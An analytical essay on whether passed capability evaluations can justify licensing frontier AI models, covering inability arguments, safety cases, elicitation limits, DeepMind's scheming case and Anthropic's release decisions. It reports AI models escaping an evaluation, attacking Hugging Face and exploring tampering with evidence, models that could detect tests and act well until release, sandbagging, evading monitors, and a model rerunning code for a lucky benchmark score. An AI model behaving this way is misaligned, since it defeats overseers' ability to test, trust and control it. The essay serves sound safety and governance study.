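If-then commitments use test results to permit release as well as to trigger restrictions. Until a test finds the dangerous capability, the developer may release its models without the extra safeguards, on the grounds that the models don't need them. Painter described the safety case for the systems of early 2025 as in effect an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm.

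The Carnegie Endowment primer says it will probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous capability in a model. It recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become mandatory when tests suggest that the capability is near. In the hospital example, the developer might apply safeguards at 10 puzzles instead of 15. This approach relies on evidence short of proof and compensates by lowering the threshold for safeguards. A regulator might justify an approval in the same way.

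### Agents that nobody can test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) makes a stronger claim. It argues that some AI systems would be too capable for anyone to test usefully, and that governments should stop developers from building them.

The claim concerns long-term planning agents. The paper defines these, according to the host of a 2024 Center for AI Policy podcast interview with Cohen, as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer plans they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent that developers train by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results. If such an agent tries to maximise its reward, and people might withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from control if it ever can.

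Suppose testers want to know whether an agent would escape their control if it had the opportunity. Giving it a real opportunity is dangerous because it may succeed. A test with a fake opportunity is uninformative, since a sufficiently capable agent may recognize that it is fake and behave well until its release.

Cohen adds that fake opportunities could work for years on less capable agents. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers reporting success, but none of those results would apply to the first agent that could recognise the test.

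Cohen and colleagues argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen said in an interview that a law would need a stand-in for capability, such as the amount of computing power used in training. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and he would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an agent was safe. He accepts that the ban would cover some harmless systems in the meantime.

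This proposal would ban models based on how their developers built them and how capable they were likely to be, rather than on evaluation results. It is narrower than a general refusal to license frontier models, since it would not restrict other kinds of AI.

The argument is mostly theoretical. It assumes, among other things, that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, doesn't rule out that it could gain by interfering with its own reward, and could take control. Cohen said in 2024 that the chatbots of the time were technically reinforcement learners but weak ones, and that their abilities came from imitating human text.

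In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity evaluation, which partly illustrates the danger of testing. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's essay for the Committee for Justice, summarises the outside investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and some looked into altering the evidence that evaluators would inspect.

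A capability test caused real harm to another company, but people kept control and learned a great deal. Depp notes that the investigation doesn't show that AI is about to escape human control.

### Evidence short of proof

The doubts about elicitation, coverage and awareness support the claim that a pass doesn't prove a model is safe, but a pass can still be evidence of safety. Passing a test with high, measured sensitivity can reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a large factor.

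Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, but they also make the weaker claim that a failure to elicit a capability does not "on its own" provide strong evidence that the capability is absent. Under the weaker claim, a failure could still be strong evidence if something else supports it, such as a check on models that testers know to be capable.

The trigger-only conclusion therefore depends on whether the upper bound that the fifth step requires for approval must be guaranteed or only supported by good evidence. No test can guarantee that a capability is below some level, but a test can sometimes provide good evidence that it probably is. Doubts about testing aren't enough to decide which standard is right, because that depends largely on how much harm a mistaken approval would do.

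Depp's essay shows that doubts about testing don't by themselves settle what should happen to a model that nobody can prove safe. Like Cohen and colleagues, Depp argues from the limits of testing, saying that no finite set of tests can prove that a model will never behave unacceptably. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid certain systems, but Depp concludes that governments shouldn't require licenses at all and that testing should guide continuous correction after release.

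### Misuse and autonomous action

The argument is weakest for misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart partly concede. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers only need to find what criminals could get out of it, not everything it could ever do. If testers are better at this than any likely attacker and still can't make the model cause harm, attackers probably can't either.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer could check this condition by comparing its testers' labour and skills with those of people who might misuse the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. Testers can also have advantages that outsiders can't buy, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it (train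 it further) on the dangerous task.

*The Elicitation Game* gives some support to fine-tuning as a way to uncover hidden capabilities. The researchers trained models to reveal certain capabilities only in response to a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Fine-tuning worked best, but the researchers had hidden the capabilities themselves, so they knew what to look for.

In the hospital example, the worry was a novice with no technical training. Suppose ten security professionals attack the replica network with a fine-tuned model, good scaffolding and 50 million tokens per attempt, and also try to deceive the staff. If they repeatedly fail, a novice using the ordinary version is unlikely to succeed. For misuse by novices, the test therefore gives an upper bound, although it holds only with some probability and only for a time.

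The same result would be much weaker evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do with the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match such attackers, whose abilities are secret. They add that a sophisticated attacker may have little use for a model that doesn't significantly exceed human ability, unless the model can automate attacks cheaply or on a new scale.

Their concession also depends on keeping the model's weights secure. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and the testers lose most of their advantage. Redwood Research similarly argues that no team can anticipate everything the research community will later invent, but that a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as techniques improve and respond if the results get worse.

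In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations were failing to meet these conditions, either by overlooking important threats or by eliciting too little of a model's capability. The AISI measurements support their view on elicitation. They also show that part of the shortfall came from the budget testers chose, which they can change.

The risk from a model acting on its own is much harder to bound than the risk from misuse, because the model might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit. Fine-tuning helps testers elicit an ability if they have examples of the dangerous task, but they have no examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Redwood Research likewise treats the risk that a model's own behaviour changes in use as separate from misuse and more complicated.

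Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can catch it doing so, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that passing them is never robust evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. After the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic recently raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty.

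A test before release may also come too late, because a powerful misaligned model could do harm during training or while the developer's own staff were using it. Misuse by outsiders is different. Unless the weights are stolen, it can't begin until outsiders get access, so a developer that finds a danger before release can still withhold the model.

A license for a general-purpose model would have to cover both kinds of risk. Passing the misuse tests might be enough if the model were clearly too weak to do serious harm by itself, but this is becoming harder to show. Painter described a set of AI research tasks that METR designed to take human experts eight hours. Models at the time already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected that models would soon score so high, even on tasks this difficult, that the tests could no longer show what the models were unable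 to do. He urged developers to prepare safety cases based on monitoring, internal controls and alignment instead.

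## How an inability argument turns test results into grounds for approval

Anyone who wants to license the hospital model because it solved only 9 of 50 puzzles has to explain why that score is informative about months of use by other people on networks the testers never saw. An inability argument is that explanation, written down so that others can check it.

### What a pass has to be joined to

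Clymer and colleagues break an inability argument based on capability evaluations into five claims:

1. If the model can't do the stand-in tasks, it can't carry out the harmful plans that the testers identified.
2. The model can't do the tasks, even after testers fine-tune it on examples of people doing them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
4. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as the approval lasts.
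5. The testers are about as good at finding harmful plans as the people who might misuse the model, and as the model itself.

A pass shows only that the model didn't do the tasks. The developer has to support the rest of the inability argument with other evidence, and some of it is hard to get. Clymer and colleagues write that nobody yet understands well when fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it misses one. It might miss one if, say, the training examples show one way to break into a computer network and the model would have succeeded by another.

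They also use "inability" strictly, to mean that the model is too weak to cause the harm even if its developer published the weights and lifted every restriction. They compare such a model to a diamond thief who is an infant and can't walk. If the thief is instead an able adult in jail, the diamond's owner is relying on a control argument, which works only while somebody keeps the restrictions in place. A regulator needs to know which kind of argument it has been given, because a customer may receive the model without the restrictions.

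The argument also covers a limited time. In Clymer and colleagues' framework, a safety case shows that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated deployment window is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. The developer would need a reassessment to extend the window. Auditors would monitor the model during the window, and the regulator would revoke the approval if the argument stopped holding.

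### From a risk to a score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. It uses claims-arguments-evidence, a standard notation for safety cases. A developer starts with a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result or a document to support it. The arguments are the steps between claims. Some divide a claim into parts. Others replace an untestable claim with a testable one, so that "the model is bad at finding weaknesses in software" becomes "the model failed these puzzles". Each step depends on an assumption that the developer has to state, in this case that the puzzles resemble real software.

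The notation also has a place for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. If the hospital model could talk a receptionist into revealing a password, that would be a defeater for the claim that a model failing the puzzles is no danger to hospitals. The developer has to answer it, perhaps with another test, or somebody has to accept it as a remaining risk.

The developer begins by choosing which attacks to consider. Goemans and colleagues describe each one by its attacker, method and target. In their example, a person without technical skills uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to test at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Research on past attacks can inform the list, but the developer still has to judge whether the list is complete and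 which attacks are easiest. That ranking reflects what is hard for people, which may differ from what is hard for a model. Governments also keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may need their help to complete the list.

No list can include attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues don't rely on inability for these. They have the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They name two ways this could fail: the harm could come faster than anyone can react, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

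In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. The objection is partly about notation, but it matters for a license because a monitoring plan shows only that the developer intends to look for new attacks, not that the model adds no unacceptable risk of them.

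Next, the developer must state how much ability would make each attack a concern. In the template, a model is dangerous if it raises a person without technical skills to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Researchers can measure how well both groups do on the puzzles without the model, although volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. But no experiment can show that the risk becomes unacceptable at that level of skill. Goemans and colleagues leave that decision to whoever sets the acceptable level of risk, who would also weigh the model's benefits. They describe that level in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one.

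The stand-in tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Researchers could partly test whether these are good stand-ins, for instance by checking whether experts can use puzzle scores to predict performance in untested conditions. In practice, much of the support would come from expert opinion. The developer has a commercial reason to pick puzzles that its model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

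Test conditions also depend on the attacker. Some attackers would simply chat with the model, while a more skilled one might build it into an agent that works by itself, so a developer may need both experiments with people and automated tests. Testers should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further rounds bring little gain. They can document this work for reviewers, but whether the effort was enough is still a judgment, especially if the attacker is a state with its own private collection of software flaws to train on. Goemans and colleagues answer that defeater by setting the threshold conservatively. In 2024 they also thought models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. Testers have since found that some models can do so when prompted, so this part of the argument now needs more support.

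The claim that the model scored below the apprentice level under these conditions is the most clearly empirical one in the argument. Independent reviewers can check it for errors.

To get from there to the conclusion that the cyber risk is acceptable, every claim along the way has to hold. Goemans and colleagues assume three of them without evidence. One is true by definition, since every attack is either of a known kind or a new one. But they also assume that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the stand-in tasks, and that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. They treat each claim as either true or false and suggest that later versions attach probabilities, which could change how a safety case looks. If an argument needs eight independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight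 are true is only 66%. The model might still be harmless if one of them is false, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the hospital model applies for a license on 1 January 2027, with this claim at the top of its safety case:

> Until 31 March 2027, this version of the model, used through the developer's servers with the listed tools, will not make people without technical training as capable of breaking into hospital networks as people with some security training.

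The stated use excludes publishing the weights, so the developer can still withdraw the model. The model solved 9 of 50 puzzles (18%), and the threshold is 15 (30%), an apparent safety margin of 12 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the model's true success rate could be as high as about 29%, so chance alone could account for nearly all of that margin.

The regulator therefore asks for a longer test. The model solves 90 of 500 independent puzzles, again 18%, but the highest plausible rate is now about 21%. This leaves 9 points below the threshold to cover everything else, including better elicitation by users. If success rises by about five points with each doubling of the token budget, as in the AI Security Institute's example, users would reach the threshold with roughly three times the testers' budget. The regulator has to judge whether users are likely to do this before the end of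 March. If they are, the developer could test with a larger budget or ask for a shorter license.

The three-month limit follows a safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), drafted for an imaginary robot manufacturer that wants to use an AI coding agent. Its claim applies to one model version, one scaffold and one set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but can't add it to the product until it passes the tests again. Under the same rule, an update to the hospital model in February would need its own tests, even though the license had a month left.

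The receptionist is still a defeater, a reason to doubt the inability argument. To address it, the developer could have novices use the model to plan phone calls to actors playing hospital staff, and report how often the actors give away a password. If the novices do no better than people without the model, in a trial large enough to detect a harmful difference, the regulator might consider the defeater answered and could then grant the license. That decision would rest on the phone trial and several judgments that the regulator could be asked to defend, as well as on the 90 solved puzzles.

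### An outside review of a real case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. In April 2026, a team of six published a critical review of it, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

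The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators read a "risk case" by outside experts alongside each safety case, as if the model were on trial. Feakins and colleagues are wary of this because authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them.

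DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge. DeepMind concludes from its tests that the model it tested lacks at least one of these capabilities.

For each test result, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. This is the same reasoning as Bayes' rule, but they gave grades in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the kind of stealth that would matter in deployment. The corresponding claims about situational awareness received the same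 two grades. The reviewers said the grading was useful mainly because it made them examine the evidence closely, so the grades are best read as informed opinion.

Their reasons are more persuasive than the grades. Most of the support came from two of the five stealth tests, one that required the model to cover its tracks and one that required it to get prohibited content past a monitor. Two others gave weak evidence against the conclusion. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model could fail all nine because it uses tools poorly. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, whereas a deployed agent with a memory could learn about its surroundings gradually.

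The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. DeepMind reasoned that because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody hid anything, but someone had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by the estimate they cite, cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

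Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses fall below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe financial harm. CrowdStrike alone refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A safety case could still rest on the claim that they rarely cause it, but DeepMind would then have to estimate how rarely and show that the estimate also applies to a model that works faster than any employee and produces more code than people can review.

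The case also doesn't define exactly what system it covers. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a deployed AI agent, with eleven components including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model. The case also covers "internal deployment" without specifying whether this means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. It doesn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to supply a definition.

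These gaps make the defeaters harder to answer. DeepMind itself had listed many of them, including that a model might act too fast for human oversight and that the tests might be too narrow. It considered them important but expected its conclusion to hold for the near future. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also added defeaters, such as that a company might give a model the awareness it lacks by describing its surroundings in the prompt. They therefore recommend showing that a model lacks both stealth and awareness, not just one of them.

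### Whether behavioral tests can be enough

Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, the reviewers make their broadest claim, which applies beyond DeepMind. They write that behavioral tests of a black-box model, one whose inner workings testers can't inspect, cannot alone provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment decision. If this is true of every frontier model, passing capability evaluations cannot justify a license without other kinds of evidence.

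The reviewers' main reason is a one-in-a-billion target, like the one that testing couldn't verify for aircraft software. If that is the target, they are right, since verifying it would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. But they take the figure from other industries, without deriving it for Gemini 2.5 Pro or saying whether it applies per hour, per year or per deployment. Clymer and colleagues' example of 0.1% per deployment window is a million times higher. A less demanding target still wouldn't make DeepMind's case sound, because its main weakness is that the tests may not resemble real use, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

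Clymer and colleagues take a more favorable view of testing. They rate capability evaluations as potentially strong enough to bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level without any other type of argument, provided that the safety margin is large. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could barely keep to a subject for a page. GPT-2 fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous ones, and this wide margin is enough to conclude, without running 3 billion trials, that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

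But they also rate these evaluations as weak in scalability, meaning that the argument stops working as models improve. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities and so fail. AISI wrote in 2024 that arguments from capability evaluations were sufficient for the models of the time, which lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. The reviewers' statement is therefore too broad if it covers weak models, but much harder to dispute for models near a dangerous threshold.

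It also applies only to tests "on their own". The reviewers want developers to add evidence about how they control changes between versions, whether anyone (including the model) could have tampered with the testing software, who has the authority to stop a release, and whether the safety staff are competent. The AI Security Institute likewise says that a full safety case would cover staff training and safety culture. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash during testing. Manufacturers still test engines against bird strikes, but as one part of a longer argument.

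### What would repair the case

The reviewers also praised DeepMind's case for its clear main claim, thoughtful tests that other researchers can use, and easy-to-follow argument. They call it unusually explicit for a public justification of deploying a frontier model, partly because DeepMind published some of the objections to it, and that explicitness gave them more to criticize.

The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had ever used the case to approve anything. The document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers concluded that the case might have been a research exercise, but judged it by the standard for a deployment decision anyway. Their findings therefore show that the published case could not have justified deployment by itself, but not that DeepMind made a bad decision because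 of it.

Some of the recommended repairs mostly involve writing things down. DeepMind could narrow its main claim to harm from scheming, define severe harm, describe the system and its users, and state what would make the case expire. Expiry conditions matter because developers are trying to improve abilities such as planning, which also make a model better at stealth. DeepMind intended the case to cover immediate successors for up to four months, but didn't tie that period to anything measurable.

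Other repairs need new evidence. The reviewers ask for tests of the whole agent with its tools and memory, a wider range of awareness tests, measures against sandbagging, and data on how well human reviewers and automated monitors catch a model trying to evade them. They also want a numerical estimate of each remaining risk and a reason for accepting it. Ruling out sandbagging may be hardest, because a model with the awareness DeepMind was testing for would also have a reason to hide that awareness.

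Even a repaired case might not be an inability case. In their August 2026 follow-up, Barrett and colleagues tried to apply DeepMind's case to the imaginary robot manufacturer and found that it depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. They suggest DeepMind's case was really a control case. They also expect inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems, citing the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

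The team could not make a convincing case for letting the manufacturer deploy the coding agent as first planned. It added physical limits on the robots and stricter checks on the agent's code, but had no test data for them yet. It then changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the safety work that might eventually justify deploying it.

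## Release decisions that rested on passed evaluations

Few developers have argued as explicitly as DeepMind did that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, but many have relied on that claim. It was the usual ground for releasing a model until about early 2025, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the companies relied on low scores, such as those on biology quizzes, without spelling out the argument.

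Models have since become good at the quizzes. Developers still base some releases on a clear pass. For others, staff had to judge whether the model had passed, or the developer stopped claiming that the model lacked the capability and relied on safeguards instead.

### How Anthropic ruled danger out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and tied them to AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards and security measures. As Anthropic described the rule in May 2025, the company had to move up a level if a model reached a threshold or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

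To decide this, testers used "rule-out" tests, which were easier than the dangerous task, so a model that failed them almost certainly lacked the dangerous ability. A high score was much weaker evidence that the model had the dangerous ability, since a model can manage the easier task but not the harder one. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as a sign that the model needed stronger safeguards. Scores in between required more evidence. The hospital model's testers could have done the same with cut-offs at 10 and 20 puzzles instead of a single threshold at 15.

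Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, passed its evaluations. Anthropic decided that the model didn't need Level 3 measures but warned that a coming model might. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the important tests, and Anthropic reported that it could not rule out the need for Level 3, though it hadn't established that the model was dangerous. It released Opus 4 that May with the Level 3 measures as a precaution. The measures included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 controls to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic added that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

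Anthropic's rule required a convincing pass before the company could go without safeguards, so doubt about the tests counted against Opus 4. A rule that required safeguards only after a test found danger would have required none. Anthropic's rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to do. Less was at stake than in a licensing decision, though, because Anthropic could still release the model with safeguards. Even that release depended on a pass, because Anthropic had to rule out that Opus 4 needed Level 4 before releasing it under Level 3.

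### Passes without published reasons

The early passes may have been less clear than the companies suggested. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined published results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually didn't explain why the results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 model did well on one biology test and matched or substantially beat human experts on three others. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below its thresholds, but for most tests it didn't explain what the thresholds meant.

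Stein-Perlman also thought many of the scores were too low. METR got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51 on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured the same model at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models, though Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

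None of the companies replied in the discussion under the post, but one commenter partly defended them, arguing that high scores exaggerate how useful a model is in practice because current tests don't require it to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes. The commenter therefore thought high thresholds made sense, but couldn't see why, on that reasoning, Anthropic treated one of its models as possibly dangerous and the other as safe.

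The defense may be right about the models. The laboratory trial that CSIS cites also found that doing well on paper didn't carry over to practical work. But the companies hadn't made this argument themselves, and someone who has only the published report can't tell whether a developer had a good reason. Other reviews found similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard and recommended more transparency in the areas where companies still disclosed little. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

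In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models for anyone to download and modify. This release needed a stronger argument because filters on OpenAI's servers couldn't protect against misuse, and users could train away any refusals. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It released the weights after concluding that even this version stayed below the level that its policy treats as high risk.

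This is inability in Clymer and colleagues' strict sense, the kind of pass that depends most on elicitation. Outsiders can keep improving the model indefinitely, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

### Releases that relied on safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month on different grounds. In a second post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman reported that within about three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all stopped claiming that their most powerful models lacked dangerous biological abilities, and now said the models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. The companies justified release by arguing that filters would keep users from getting this help and security would keep extremists from getting the weights.

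Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in Transformer's article that inability arguments would fail over the next year, and for biology they failed within months.

The quality of the new arguments varied. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though neither had a complete safety case. DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters. xAI's claims were dubious, since its model didn't refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. xAI may have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose, however. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its own security standard, it weakened the standard so that it no longer covered insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman presumed Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard.

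These releases fit the trigger-only view quite well. Test results led to restrictions, and most of the case for release came from elsewhere. But, as the AI Security Institute had predicted, the companies still made claims about what their models couldn't do. They said the models could help extremists but not states, and the companies' safeguards were adequate only if that was true.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

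Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's test results, gives different grounds for releasing the model for each danger.

| Danger | What the tests found | What Anthropic relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known biological weapons | Scores of 0.79 and 0.90 on the two virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 calls for safeguards | The Level 3 safeguards |
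| Helping skilled teams develop far more destructive ones | Many critical errors in a trial with experts, but scores above the rule-out level on all six computational biology tasks | The trial and the judgment of outside experts |
| Replacing an entry-level AI researcher | Scores at or above most rule-out thresholds | Staff impressions and a survey |
| Cyberattacks | Nearly 100% on a standard set of hacking puzzles | No formal threshold; new monitoring and safeguards |

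The trial in the second row comes closest to an ordinary pass. Experts with doctorates used the model to write protocols for reconstructing a virus, and their protocols averaged 6.6 critical errors. A higher average is more reassuring. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as a warning sign, then lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, which made the trial easier to pass. An average of 6.6 passes under either threshold. Participants who used the previous model averaged only 5.6 critical errors, but they had four days instead of three.

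The threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had built its rule-out tests from small research tasks, because a model that couldn't do those couldn't do the whole job. Opus 4.6 could do most of them. On one set it scored 0.612, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6. In another test, it had to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with the usual scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one, so it passed the 40-hour mark only with the experimental scaffold.

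Saturation of this kind removes evidence that a model is safe, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Replacing that evidence is difficult because a harder test needs longer tasks. The weaknesses that Anthropic's staff still saw in Opus 4.6 appeared in week-long, loosely specified projects, and a company can't easily turn many of those into a test that it can run before every release.

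Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding would be more than 50% likely to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

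Anthropic admitted that the case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous for Opus 4.6 than for any previous model, and placed the model in a "gray zone". It also disclosed that its engineers, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. A misaligned model could exploit this, though Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals.

Because of these doubts, Anthropic also did some of what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible. The report gave Anthropic a second argument for release in case it was wrong to judge that the model was below the threshold.

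### METR's outside review

In October 2025, METR reviewed a practice version of the sabotage report, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published as *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In spring 2026, it reviewed the claim about AI research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, a regular assessment of all the company's models.

In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

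METR objected mainly to the survey. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers could mean that everyone thought the chance was 1% or that everyone thought it was 45%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its introduction said that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. One of them never directly answered the question, so METR considered it inaccurate to report that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

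METR also thought the survey asked about too narrow a danger. AI systems could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the direction of research. Nobody would be fully replaced, but AI progress could become much faster, with many of the same risks.

METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible claim that it had automated a risky field of science. Those months of use came after Anthropic made its decision in February. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report's evidence. A regulator with only that evidence would have had good reason to refuse a license, or at least to ask for METR's tests first.

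METR wasn't fully independent in this review, because its agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. METR's review also excluded the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons because METR lacks expertise in that area.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the new policy

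In April 2026 Anthropic stopped using its automated research tests to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview still includes the scores for comparison with earlier models, but the company wrote that the tests no longer gave evidence that capabilities fell short of the threshold. Its remaining evidence was noisy trends in model performance and subjective reports from its own staff.

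Anthropic's main reason for its conclusion was that employees had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their research, and Anthropic acknowledged that its basis was hard to show to others. The company published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model was supposed to make code run faster, but it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code until it got a lucky measurement, which it recorded as a new best. These examples make the judgment more believable, but because they are a few selected failures, they don't show how often the model succeeds.

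Anthropic also repeated the survey, with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Unlike in February, Anthropic did not discuss the answers with the respondents, though it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers.

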